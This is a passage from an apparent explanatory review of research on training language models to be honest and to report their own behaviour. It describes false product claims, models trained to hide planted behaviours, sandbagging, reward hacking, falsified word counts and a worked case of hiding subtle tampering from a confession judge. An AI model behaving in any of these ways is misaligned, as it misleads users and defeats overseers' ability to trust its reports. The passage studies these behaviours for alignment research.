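A bad purchase could result from the assistant's confusion rather than from dishonesty. In a follow-up paper, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, examined the models trained on immediate ratings more closely. They varied what the assistant knew about the cheapest product and counted how often Llama-3-8B claimed that it had the feature the customer wanted:

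| What the assistant knows | Claims before training | Claims after training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| The feature is not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The researchers also estimated the model's belief about the feature from the probabilities it gave the options in a multiple-choice question. After training, the model's claims depended much less on that belief. They conclude that the model had become indifferent to reporting the facts more than confused about them. This is dishonesty rather than error under Friedl and colleagues' definition.

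The follow-up did not test models trained on hindsight ratings, and the original paper gives no rate of false claims for them, so there is no direct comparison. Indirect evidence favours hindsight ratings. On the hallucination tests in the TrustLLM benchmark, Llama-3-8B scored 0.44 before training, 0.43 after training on immediate ratings and 0.50 after training on hindsight ratings, although all the training was about shopping.

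### Why the false claim stops paying

Liang and colleagues give an example of how hindsight changes the incentive. A customer wants the cheapest television that can play 3D films. Option A costs $1,807 and option B costs $1,475, and both can play them. Option C costs $953, but its description doesn't mention 3D. The assistant trained on immediate ratings said that all three could play 3D films, and the customer bought C. The assistant trained on hindsight ratings said that C's description didn't specify whether it could, and the customer bought B.

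Suppose there is a 30% chance that C can play 3D films. Buying C then has an average benefit of 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × (−1) = −0.4. Buying B has a benefit of 1 if C can't play them and 953/1,475 = 0.65 if C can, so its average benefit is 0.89.

| What the assistant says about C | Customer buys | Benefit the customer expects | Average real benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| It can play 3D films | C | 1 | −0.4 |
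| 3D is not specified | B | 0.89 | 0.89 |

The false claim raises the customer's expectations but can't change the television. The *foresight value*, Liang and colleagues' term for the expected benefit, depends on the customer's beliefs, which the assistant can influence. The *hindsight value* depends on how the simulator represents the world, and developers can keep this independent of the assistant's claims by leaving the conversation out of the simulator's prompt.

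Hindsight ratings can also penalize statements that are true but misleading, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. A fact-checker might approve such statements. *Machine Bullshit* reports a regression in which, after training on immediate ratings, these statements were associated with a loss of 0.89 in the customer's benefit, compared with 0.53 for unsupported claims.

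In the shopping case, unlike the biopsy case, the assistant starts out knowing more than the rater. It could read the product descriptions all along, so hindsight mostly gives the rater facts that the assistant already had. The outcomes are also simulated, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge in the first version of the paper that the method has no privileged information about real outcomes.

### Good results without honest statements

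Hindsight ratings reward the assistant for what the customer does, not for the accuracy of what it says. Suppose the chance that option C can play 3D films is 90% instead of 30%. Buying C then has an average benefit of 0.80, compared with 0.68 for B. If a cautious customer would buy B after hearing that 3D is not specified, the assistant gets a higher average rating by stating firmly that C can play 3D films. Exaggerating in this way raises its average rating whenever the chance is above about 85%. Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster who believed the chance was 90% would do best by stating 90%.

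A falsehood can also go unpenalized if the outcome doesn't expose it. Liang and colleagues report a case in which a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two suitable models cost $950 and $770. The assistant trained with hindsight said that only the $950 model met the requirement, and the customer bought it. The real benefit was 770/950 = 0.81, but the customer learned only that the purchase was suitable. The researchers also tried *oracle hindsight*, which gives the rater full information about the outcome. This information is easy to provide in a simulated shop, but much harder to provide for advice about a career or an investment.

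Customers who buy nothing may learn even less. In the user study, they received no new information before the second rating. If an assistant had wrongly told them that nothing was suitable, they would have missed a good purchase without finding out.

Other harms may come too late. Liang and colleagues proved that stopping a simulation after N steps changes the estimated difference in benefit between two policies by at most

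γ^(N+1) (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ),

where r_max and r_min are the largest and smallest possible benefits of a single step, and γ is how much each step counts relative to the one before. If benefits lie between −1 and 1 and γ is 0.9, the possible error is 6.3 after 10 steps and 0.09 after 50. The closer γ is to 1, the longer the simulation has to run.

### When the simulator is wrong

Liang and colleagues argue that an inaccurate simulator gives the assistant no reason to mislead, because its errors don't depend on what the assistant says. In one test, they replaced the 70-billion-parameter simulator with the assistant's own 7-billion-parameter model. The real benefit after PPO fell from 0.18 to 0.12, still far above the −0.71 obtained with immediate ratings.

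Even if the assistant can't influence a simulator's regular mistakes, it can learn them. If the simulator gives option C a 90% chance of playing 3D films when the true chance is 30%, the false claim earns 0.80 in training and the honest reply earns 0.68, so training rewards evaluator simulation. Checking whether a product has a listed feature is also much easier than simulating the effects of medical or financial advice.

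The simulated customer is another possible source of error. To check it, Liang and colleagues had 30 people judge each of ten scenarios. The model preferred the same shop as the majority in all ten, and its purchases matched people's 95% of the time. These results are reassuring about shopping, but a description of a user can look reasonable and still lack the information needed to reproduce that user's behaviour (*Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity*, 2026). Bias or overconfidence in an AI judge can also distort what the trained model learns (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2026).

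Hindsight can cause a different problem, an imitation gap, if it reaches the model through a teacher instead of a rating. *AdviSD* (2026) uses self-distillation to train a model that advises another AI agent. For each piece of advice, the teacher reads a review written after the task ended. To prevent this gap, the prompt tells the teacher not to use later facts in earlier advice. Kim and colleagues found it insufficient to tell an informed teacher to express more uncertainty, so this instruction may not be enough either.

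### Correcting for what the rater believed

When nobody can show raters the outcome, developers could account for what the raters thought had happened. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) gives the example of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Raters watching a video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. Ordinary training would reward the hand for hovering there. Developers who knew that the raters believed they had seen a grasp could reward grasping instead.

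Lang and colleagues tried this kind of correction on four versions of their software problems, using simulated raters whose beliefs they knew exactly. The corrected method found the best behaviour in three of them, while standard RLHF found it in none. The correction failed in the fourth because raters with different values can give identical ratings. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant was hiding errors, so it is impossible to work out from the ratings how much the rater values each case separately.

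Real raters' beliefs are much harder to specify. Lang and Forré therefore represent a belief as a list of features that the rater thinks are present, such as "the hand grasped the ball", instead of as a probability for every possible course of events. They prove that an inexact model of these beliefs can be enough if it is able to express everything the true model can and leaves no ambiguity about the rater's values. They suggest building such a model from the internal representations of a large AI model, but their paper is purely theoretical.

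## Models trained to describe behaviours planted by their developers

Privileged information can also be about the model itself. If developers fine-tune a chatbot to pick the cheapest house on every list, they know the right answer when someone asks the chatbot, "What do you do that is unusual?" The question doesn't hint at the answer, so the model can answer correctly only by using information in its own weights.

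A planted behaviour, unlike a biopsy result, is already somewhere in the network, and training may teach the model to describe it. Developers want this to work because ordinary training also produces behaviours that nobody intended, and a model that could describe those would be much easier to check.

### One adapter for hundreds of models

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) planted known behaviours in 682 variants of one language model, which was Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct in most experiments. One variant mentioned tidal pools in any context, another introduced errors when asked to fix spelling, and another played down fire risks. To plant a behaviour, they usually described it in the model's *system prompt* (standing instructions given before a conversation), collected responses that showed the behaviour, and fine-tuned a copy of the model on those responses.

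They then trained an *introspection adapter*, a single small set of extra weights that works with every variant. At each step they attached it to several variants, asked questions such as "Are there unique behaviors you display only on specific prompts?", and adjusted only the adapter to reduce

−ln P(yᵢ | x, variant i with the adapter),

where x is the question and yᵢ is a true description of variant i's behaviour. An adapter that couldn't draw on the variant's weights could only make the kind of blind guess that Kang and colleagues observed. With hundreds of behaviours to choose from, it would almost always be wrong.

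On new behaviours of the kinds used in training, Qwen3 models with an adapter gave correct descriptions 37.7% of the time at 0.6 billion parameters and 77.3% at 14 billion. Without an adapter, the rate stayed below 10% at every size. A minimal adapter in a single layer kept 68.9% of the full adapter's performance. Shenoy and colleagues conclude that the model already holds the information in a form close to words, and that the adapter mostly helps the model report it.

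The researchers added a second stage to reduce invented reports. They kept a tenth of the behaviours out of the first stage, collected the adapter's descriptions of them, and had another model score each description from 1 to 10. They then used DPO to favour descriptions that scored at least 7 over ones that scored at least 2 points lower, and true descriptions over descriptions of unrelated behaviours.

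A small example shows why this helps. Suppose some variants look alike to the adapter, and 60% of them have behaviour A while 40% have behaviour B. After the first stage, the ideal adapter names A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, so it is right in 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of cases. After DPO on such pairs, the ideal odds of naming A instead of B are

(0.6/0.4) × (0.6/0.4)^(1/β),

where a larger β keeps the adapter closer to the first stage. With β at 0.1, a common setting, the odds are about 86 to 1. The adapter then names A nearly every time and is right in 60% of cases. This makes its reports more honest by Friedl and colleagues' definition, but they still express no doubt.

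### Behaviours that models were trained to hide

AuditBench, a harder test, consists of 56 models, each with one of 14 worrying behaviours, such as excessive deference to users or secretly promoting Russia's interests, and each further trained not to admit it. An AI investigator questioned every model and succeeded if any of its ten guesses about the model's behaviour was right. It succeeded 59% of the time with the adapter, 53% with the next best tool, and 44% with the best tool that reads a model's internal activity. The 6-point lead is modest, and allowing ten guesses makes success easier. But the adapter had never been trained on models like these, and with it 50 of the 56 models described their behaviour correctly at least once.

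Shenoy and colleagues also tested nine models trained to obey harmful requests written in a cipher. When each model's reports were summarised as five guesses, the guesses included the loss of normal refusals 57.8% of the time. The reports never mentioned the cipher.

Another model had learned 52 habits that exploit a reward model's errors. In answers to 100 questions, it admitted 16 of the habits with the adapter and 2 without. It never stated the objective behind them, which was to score well with the reward model. Each of the adapter's training labels described one behaviour, so training never rewarded a model for explaining what several behaviours had in common.

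The last test used two models that deliberately performed below their ability. Ten earlier detection methods had failed to identify them reliably. With the adapter, the models claimed hidden underperformance in 33.0% of their responses, compared with 15.8% for similar models that did not underperform. But the details were mostly wrong. A typical response said that the model would get questions about current events wrong unless the user gave a password, which is how the underperforming variants in the adapter's training worked. Shenoy and colleagues acknowledge that the two models may share some unrelated feature with those variants, and that they had no harmless models for comparison.

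### Invented reports

The false-positive rate of 15.8% is part of a wider problem. When Shenoy and colleagues attached the adapter to the original model, which had no planted behaviour, the model often claimed behaviours from the training set. The labels make this unsurprising, because every variant in training had something to report and "I do nothing unusual" was never the right answer.

Adding a category of harmless roles, such as a safety-minded medical expert, to the adapter's training labels reduced its correct reports of one group of harmful AuditBench behaviours from 40.5% to 25.6% on average. The researchers suspect that training on so many harmless examples biased the adapter against reporting harmful behaviour.

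Some labels were also wrong about the model. Some variants never showed the behaviour the developers had tried to plant when tested, but training still rewarded them for claiming it. In a small comparison, removing such cases from one category made little difference, perhaps because the fine-tuning had left traces in the weights even where it hadn't changed the behaviour.

Asking narrower questions helped. When Shenoy and colleagues added yes-or-no questions about particular behaviours to the training, the adapter answered over 90% of such questions correctly. This format lets the model deny a behaviour, but the investigator has to think of the behaviour first.

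### Teaching a model to admit what it can already see

An adapter has to make a model both able and willing to describe itself. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, studied only willingness. They gave GPT-4.1 a hidden objective in its system prompt and told it to keep the objective secret. Because the objective was in the prompt, the model only had to repeat what it had read to report it.

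Self-report fine-tuning used 385 school-level questions, each with one correct answer and one false one. Each answer became a short conversation, 770 in all, in which the assistant gives the answer, the user asks whether it was true, and the assistant replies honestly. Because the developers knew which answers were false, they didn't need a judge to grade the admissions, unlike in most training on confessions about particular answers. GPT-4.1 learned both to make the errors and to admit them.

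They then tested the model on four long tasks. In one, it booked flights for a conference while secretly choosing only American Airlines, even though other flights were much cheaper. Afterwards an interrogator asked whether it had a hidden objective. The researchers scored the answers by

F1 = 2PR/(P + R),

where P is the share of admissions that were true and R is the share of hidden objectives that the model admitted. The original GPT-4.1 never admitted one, so its score was 0. After the fine-tuning, the score was 0.98. The model also revealed between 28% and 100% of the details of its objective, depending on the task, where the original model revealed none. It was still just as likely to carry out the objective.

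The training worked better when its labels matched the model's beliefs than when they matched the facts. Li, Phuong and Tan repeated the training with difficult questions that GPT-4.1 got wrong in all ten attempts, usually with the same answer. In one version, the assistant called its answers true or false according to the facts, which the developers knew better than the model did. This taught the model to deny things it believed, and the effect on its honesty about hidden objectives largely disappeared. In the other version, the assistant followed the model's mistaken beliefs, and much of the effect returned.

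Training on the false answers also mattered. When the researchers trained GPT-4.1 only on the admissions that followed those answers, it revealed no details of its objectives on any task. It had already judged 99% of such answers correctly before training, so the admissions taught it little. Training on the false answers alone reduced that figure to 72%, which left some dishonesty for training on the admissions to correct.

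The fine-tuned model may have revealed its secrets partly because it had become less obedient to its system prompt. When a user's instruction contradicted that prompt, the model followed the prompt in 61% of cases, down from 72%. Li, Phuong and Tan think the drop in obedience is unlikely to be the main cause. Their results may also not apply to objectives that a model acquired in training and can't read in its prompt.

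### Labels measured from the model's own computation

Developers can also get labels by experimenting on a model. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025), one experiment ran a model on "Paris is the capital of" and replaced part of its internal activity with its activity on "Rome is the capital of". The label recorded whether the output changed, and to what. Another experiment gave the model a multiple-choice question with a hint such as "Hint: B", then removed the hint to see whether the answer changed.

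The researchers trained a copy of Qwen3-8B to predict these results from a description of each intervention, and trained Llama-3.1-8B on the same data about Qwen. The figures show how often the whole prediction was right:

| Model making the prediction | Replaced activity | Removed hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |

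Most of the ability came from training, since the untrained model rarely reported that a hint would change its answer. But Qwen predicted its own results better than Llama predicted Qwen's. This is evidence of *privileged access*, a model's ability to use information about itself that an outside observer lacks.

Developers can also measure a model's decision weights. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained Qwen3 models to choose products on behalf of 100 fictional characters. For Gregor Samsa, for example, the model chose between washing machines that differed in price, noise and three other attributes. The researchers gave each attribute a random weight, which the model never saw, and labeled the option with the higher weighted total as the right choice. They then estimated the model's weights from its choices and compared them with the weights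 it stated when asked.

The largest model learned to choose well long before it could explain its choices. Partway through training, the weights it used had a correlation of 0.82 with the intended ones, but the weights it reported had a correlation of only 0.25 with those it used. By the end of training, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although the researchers had trained it only to choose. Smaller models learned to choose about as well but did not learn to report their weights.

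Training on the reports themselves also works. According to *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), fine-tuning two models on accurate reports in an earlier experiment of this kind raised correlations from 0.54 and 0.50 to 0.74 and 0.75 for unfamiliar kinds of choices. Reports also improved for preferences the models already had, from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70. Because the weights were random, common-sense guesses about what people like can't explain the models' accuracy on them. But the models could have learned a fact about themselves, such as "I care about noise", and recalled it without examining how they decide.

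To look for evidence of this inside the network, Atkinson and colleagues compared 32 pairs of models that chose equally well but differed in how accurately they reported. For each model, they measured how much each part of the newly trained weights contributed to choosing and to reporting. The similarity between the two patterns was 0.34 in the accurate models and 0.08 in the inaccurate ones, where 1 would mean identical patterns. The accurate reports therefore seem to depend on some of the same parts of the network as the choices. The measure doesn't require checking the report itself, so it could be useful when nobody knows the right answer.

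### Does a model know itself better than others do?

If a model draws on its own workings to describe its behaviour, its descriptions should contradict its training labels where those labels no longer fit. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) tested this by training Qwen3-8B to say how its answers would change without a certain cue, such as a hint or a description of the user's job. The labels came from the model before training, and the training slightly altered its behaviour, so some of them became out of date.

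On test questions where the old and new behaviour differed, the model's explanations matched its new behaviour 79% of the time for hints, 82% for moral judgements and 63% for refusals. A model that had learned to predict the labeler would have described the old behaviour. The researchers then trained the model on answers to nonsense questions, without explanations of those answers. It explained its behaviour on these questions correctly 90.5% of the time, while a model without that training predicted the behaviour only at chance.

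This result is the best evidence that a model can report on itself rather than repeat its labels, but it depends on how the model is trained. Guo and colleagues used a penalty to keep the model's behaviour close to the original. Without the penalty, the behaviour changed more, and the explanations fitted the old model better than the new one. When they replaced some labels with random wrong ones, the effect persisted as long as at least 70% of the labels matched the model's current behaviour, but collapsed at 60%.

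In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) found no privileged access when they asked more varied questions. They collected surprising behaviours from ordinary conversations and edited the prompts to find what caused them. For example, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed a piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". They then trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how such edits would change their own behaviour and each other's. Each model improved at predicting its own behaviour, but the other model did just as well when trained on the same data, and so did Claude Opus 4.8 from reading the conversation alone.

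These results are compatible if privileged access matters only when the answer depends on something specific to the model. Anyone who reads the code can guess that the names "max" and "min" are misleading, but predicting what happens after someone replaces part of a network's activity is much harder.

*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) supports this reading. The researchers trained simple classifiers to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. Some received the model's own internal activity as it read the question, and others received a different model's activity. Across full sets of questions, the model's own activity gave no consistent advantage. But the models both succeeded or both failed on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics questions, so a classifier given a different model's activity could do well by detecting whether that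 model would succeed.

Ashuach and colleagues then looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, a model's own activity now gave better predictions, closing about 5% of the remaining distance to a perfect score. In mathematics it still gave no advantage. Selecting questions this way probably favours a model's own activity, because the other model's success is misleading on them, but it had no such effect in mathematics, so it can't easily explain the whole difference. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that models differ in which facts they remember, while any model can detect a mathematics problem's difficulty from its text. Their classifiers show only that a model's activity contains the information, and the model might not use it when describing itself.

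Other comparisons also give mixed results. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's own explanations helped predict its behaviour better than explanations by models from other families that had given the same answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites a study in which models were no better at judging their own sampling temperature (the setting that controls how random their answers are) than at judging that of other models.

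Even where a model has an advantage in describing itself, closely related models may share it. When Li, Guo and colleagues trained models to describe what individual features inside Llama-3.1-8B represent, a copy of that model scored 76.2 out of 100 and the older Llama-3-8B scored 77.0, but Qwen3-8B scored only 70.3. The advantage depended on having similar internal representations, which a different model can also have.

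Shenoy and colleagues don't claim that their adapters produce introspection in this strict sense, and they leave testing for it to future work. The adapter's reports must depend on the variant's weights, since the questions are the same for every variant. But the weights might reveal a behaviour in ways that have little to do with self-knowledge.

### Cues left by the planting method

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of examples can leave obvious traces. Karvonen and colleagues describe models that keep a word secret. A tool that reads their internal activity can often find the word only by looking for a concept that appears nowhere in the conversation. An adapter could learn to do the same. A model trained to mention tidal pools in any context may represent them internally whatever the question, and the adapter may only need to name them.

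To guard against such cues, Shenoy and colleagues rewrote responses that stated the planted rule outright, mixed in ordinary conversations, and added examples where a false trigger appeared and the model behaved normally. The results on AuditBench suggest that the adapter learned more than the traces of one planting method, though it did much worse on unfamiliar models than on familiar ones. For Qwen3-14B, training on more categories of behaviour raised the share of correct reports from 20.5% to 64.4% on new behaviours of familiar kinds, but only from 1.9% to about 10% on AuditBench.

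The method used to plant a behaviour can greatly affect how hard the behaviour is to detect. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven methods to give small models the same three quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They matched how often the models showed each quirk, then tried to detect it with four tools that read the models' internal activity. The quirk was often harder to detect when the researchers had worked it into the model's normal training data, and much harder when the model had learned it by copying another model's answers. They did not test introspection adapters, but an adapter that relies on the same traces in the model's internal activity would have the same difficulty.

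Models are also worse at reporting behaviours they had before the adapter was trained. Shenoy and colleagues took two AuditBench models, planted further behaviours in copies of them, and trained adapters to report only the added behaviours. One of the original models gave uniformly positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers, and the other cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test results. With these adapters, the models described their original behaviour in 8% and 10% of responses. When Shenoy and colleagues instead planted the same two behaviours after training the adapter, the rates were 22% and 26%.

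The labels favoured leaving out the original behaviours, so it is surprising that the adapter reported them at all. But the low reporting rates are a serious limitation, because developers most need to find behaviours that their main training produced by accident, and they can't write labels for those in advance.

Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, therefore measured accidental changes and used the measurements as labels. They collected 213 publicly available fine-tuned models, most of them trained for purposes unrelated to safety audits, and gave each one 1,523 safety-related test prompts. Another model scored every response from 1 to 5 for how far it complied with a harmful request. For each category of harm, such as violence or cybercrime, the label came from the difference

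average score of the fine-tuned model − average score of the original model.

For example, if fine-tuning on customer-service conversations raises the cybercrime score from 1.5 to 2.3, the model should report that it has become riskier in that category. Adapters trained this way also worked on models and categories of harm absent from their training. The method avoids the artificial traces that planting leaves, but the developers now know only what their tests measured. If a model became more harmful in a way the prompts didn't cover or the scoring model didn't detect, the developers would train it to report that nothing had changed.

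## Models trained to confess to a judge

A model that can describe its general habits may still hide that it cut corners in the answer it just gave. OpenAI trained a model to report such faults in a separate statement, called a *confession*. The basic version of this training uses no privileged information. The AI judge that scores the confession has less information about what happened than the model does, so the model's incentive to be honest depends on what the judge is likely to detect.

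### A report with its own reward

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) attributes much bad behaviour to rewards that combine many aims, such as correctness, style and safety. A model can sometimes score well with an answer that only looks good, and admitting this would lower its score. OpenAI therefore rewards the confession separately, and only for honesty.

After the model answers a request, a system message tells it to write a report. In the report, the model lists every instruction and goal the answer should have met, including unstated ones, states whether the answer met each of them, and mentions any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls. The judge scores the report for completeness and accuracy, and this score never affects the reward for the answer. If the model cheated on a programming test and wasn't caught, it keeps the reward for its answer and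 can earn another by admitting what it did. Barak, Wu and colleagues, who worked on the method, compare it to an anonymous tip line where the model can turn itself in.

In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote a word count in brackets after each sentence to make the letter look correct, but one sentence marked "(12)" had 20 words. In its confession, the model reported that it had not met the sentence-length requirement.

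The judge receives the request, the answer, the instruction to confess and the confession. It doesn't receive the reasoning that the model wrote before answering, although the model can draw on that reasoning when it confesses. The judge also isn't told whether the answer really followed the instructions. OpenAI points out that if developers knew that, they could penalize violations directly.

The written reasoning might help the judge detect a lie, but a judge that relied on it would fail if future models reasoned in ways that people can't read. Barak and colleagues want confessions to remain useful in that case. OpenAI reports that confessions also work for answers written without any reasoning. Barak and colleagues value the reasoning as separate evidence too, because the only pressure on it is to help the model complete its task.

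### What GPT-5 Thinking admitted

OpenAI trained a version of its GPT-5 Thinking model to confess, using relatively little data and computation. It then tested the model on unfamiliar tasks that tempt models to cheat, scheme, make up facts or ignore instructions. Each test has one of four outcomes:

| Answer | Model confesses to a violation | Model reports no violation |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the instructions | False positive | True negative |
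| Broke the instructions | True positive | False negative |

On average across the tests, 4.4% of all answers were false negatives, meaning violations that the model concealed or missed. The share of violations that went unconfessed is higher. It would be about 9% if half the answers broke the instructions, and 44% if only a tenth did.

According to OpenAI, almost all the false negatives came from ambiguous instructions or mistakes that the model had not noticed. These confessions are false but honest by Friedl and colleagues' definition, because they match what the model believes. Confessions therefore can't reveal faults the model doesn't know about.

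Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a somewhat improved version of the training. The training made little difference when the model had behaved well. When it had behaved badly, the model often said before training that it was unsure whether it had, but after training it more often said plainly that it had failed to meet a goal.

The exception was a test of *sandbagging*, or deliberate underperformance, in which the model read that its developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50%. After training, the model's confessions on this test appeared to get worse. In most of the failures, it admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say it had done so to stay within the limit. Some of these cases were borderline, but critics found the result worrying because earlier experiments had shown that the threat of non-deployment causes this behaviour, which makes confusion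 a less convincing explanation than usual. The researchers accept that confessions are currently better at revealing what a model did than why, and they want to study this further before using confessions in deployed models.

In a small independent reproduction with a model of about 8 billion parameters, confessions also became more honest during training. They stayed honest when system prompts pressured the model to lie, except when a prompt used an explicit jailbreak (text written to override a model's training). Honesty depended heavily on whether the model could check its own work.

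### Why admitting a fault can be the better bet

The judge can make mistakes, so a model might learn to deceive it as well. The argument for expecting honesty is that a true admission of cheating is easier to support with evidence than a false denial. Suppose an honest attempt at a hard programming problem has a 10% chance of passing the tests and a trick has a 50% chance. Training on the answer then favours the trick. When the model writes its confession, a denial may also have a 50% chance of deceiving the judge. But if the model admits to the trick, it can point to the line of code the judge needs to check. If the judge accepts such an admission 90% of the time, training on the confession favours honesty. OpenAI expects this advantage to be largest for flagrant and deliberate misbehaviour, because the model then has the most evidence to offer.

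OpenAI tested this by training a model with a weak judge that scored both its answers and its confessions. The tasks set word limits for each sentence, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to deceive it with false word counts, so the judge's verdicts on the answers became less accurate. Over the same period, the confessions became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly all its violations. This is good evidence that a judge too weak to score answers can still score confessions. However, a wrong word count is unusually easy to verify once the model has pointed it out.

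The argument also assumes that the model can't predict which denials will succeed. In the programming example, a model that always admits its tricks earns 0.9 on average if the judge gives 1 for every confession it accepts. A model that always denies them earns 0.5. But a model that knew exactly which half of its denials would succeed could lie in those cases and confess in the others, and would earn

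0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95.

Such a model would be practising evaluator simulation. The OpenAI researchers agree that a model that can predict the judge perfectly may well learn to say whatever it can get away with. They expect honesty to be safer for a model that predicts the judge imperfectly, especially if the judge can use more computation than the model did.

### A fault that the judge would almost never notice

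A model that predicts the judge imperfectly can still get more reward by hiding a fault than by confessing it. In a discussion of the method, one critic imagined a model that has subtly tampered with a measurement. The judge has a 0.1% chance of noticing this on its own. If the model discloses the tampering, there is a 5% chance that the judge misunderstands the explanation and marks the confession as inaccurate. With a reward of 1 for an accepted confession and 0 for a rejected one, the model averages 0.999 if it stays silent and 0.95 if it discloses. It gets the most reward by admitting a few trivial faults, which make its report look complete, and leaving out the tampering.

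More generally, let c be the chance that the judge catches an omission, m the chance that it misreads a disclosure, and k an extra penalty for an omission that it catches. Silence then earns 1 − c(1 + k) on average and disclosure earns 1 − m, so disclosure is better only if

c(1 + k) > m.

The OpenAI researchers replied that they were exploring two remedies, which change different parts of this inequality. Giving the judge more computation should raise c, and might also lower m. A heavy penalty for leaving something out raises k. Another participant in the discussion suggested training on tasks in which developers already know how the model could cheat, so that the judge knows what to look for. The table applies each remedy to the critic's example, keeping the chance of a misreading at 5%:

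| Situation | Chance of catching silence | Extra penalty | Silence earns | Disclosure earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.1% | 0 | 0.999 | 0.95 |
| More computation for the judge | 10% | 0 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Heavier penalty | 0.1% | 100 | 0.899 | 0.95 |
| Developers know the flaw | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0.95 |

In this example, the judge would have to notice the tampering at least 50 times as often, or the extra penalty would have to be more than 49 times the reward for an accepted confession. A penalty that large could lead the model to report every imaginable fault. The researchers see some advantage in this, because a model can form a habit of mentioning every difficult judgement call, even when nobody is sure how to resolve it. But a long list of doubtful faults would be less useful to the reader.

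The critic proposed a bonus for the worst fault that the model accurately confesses. If the judge understands disclosures 95% of the time, a bonus of just over 5% of the normal reward is enough to make disclosure worthwhile. If it understands them only 20% of the time, the bonus must be about four times the normal reward. However, the model can also earn the bonus by inventing a fault that the judge believes.

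In the tasks with known flaws, the judge has privileged information about the flaw before it reads the confession, while the model receives only the task and can't see the judge's information. Li, Phuong and Tan's self-report fine-tuning relied on a simple version of this advantage, because the developers knew which of the model's answers were false.

Developers wouldn't have to plant every flaw. Suppose the model can't distinguish planted flaws from others, and planted flaws make up a fraction f of the subtle faults it could hide. The judge catches silence about all of these and about 0.1% of the rest, so

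c = f + 0.001(1 − f).

With no extra penalty, disclosure is then better for every subtle fault once f is above 4.9%. But if the model can recognize the planted faults, it does best by confessing only those. A capable model could learn to detect artificial tests, and the critic added that models may often be almost certain that they are not in training. Developers will also find it hard to plant kinds of faults they haven't thought of.

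### Pressure on the written reasoning

Confessions give a model a reason to speak openly, but training can also discourage openness. To estimate how training affects a model's written reasoning, Google analysed an existing small run that did not contribute to any production model (Google, *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026, quoted in Cheng, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, 2026). Whatever produced the reward in this run had access to the reasoning, and the model sometimes took shortcuts that exploited the reward.

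During this run, the terms that models use when discussing such shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while solution features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts grew in proportion to those features, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46.

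In a comparable run where the reward was assigned without access to the reasoning, the model discussed shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. The pressure on the reasoning therefore probably caused the model's silence about shortcuts in the other run.

In Google's run, the model probably lowered its reward by openly mentioning a shortcut, whereas OpenAI's model earns a reward for admitting one in a confession. OpenAI's model can therefore be rewarded both for cheating and for admitting it. If developers began using confessions to decide which answers to penalize, the model would have the same reason to stay silent as Google's. For this reason, OpenAI presents confessions as a way to find bad behaviour, not to prevent it.

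### A separate persona for the report

OpenAI trains the same weights to answer and to confess, so training on confessions could in principle change the answers too. *Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) instead puts the reporting behaviour, called an honest persona, in an adapter like the one used by Shenoy and colleagues. The adapter is off while the model answers. The software then switches it on and adds a short instruction to review the answer, and the model writes a review that ends with PASS or FAIL. The software then deletes the review from the conversation so that it can't influence later answers.

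Dietz and colleagues explain why the labels for such training need hidden information. If someone who saw only the answer could have written the reviews, the persona would most easily learn to imitate that outside reviewer. They therefore had the model do each task twice, once with a neutral system prompt and once with a prompt that encouraged a fault. For an essay review, the second prompt might tell the model to avoid upsetting the user. Claude Sonnet 4.5 saw both prompts and both answers, and wrote a review of each answer for the persona to learn from. The persona saw only one prompt and its answer, so the privileged information was how the model behaved under the other prompt, which helps show whether the encouragement changed its answer.

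They tested the method on a version of Llama-3.3-70B that had learned to exploit a reward model's invented biases, such as a preference for answers that mention countries' populations. Further training had taught it never to admit this. In the test, half the answers exploited a bias and half did not:

| Reviewer | Exploiting answers detected | Clean answers passed |
|---|---|---|
| The model without the persona | 0% | 100% |
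| Ordinary Llama-3.3-70B | 46.1% | 98.3% |
| Persona trained on ordinary Llama's answers | 96.6% | 95.3% |
| Persona trained on the tested model's own answers | 96.3% | 95.6% |

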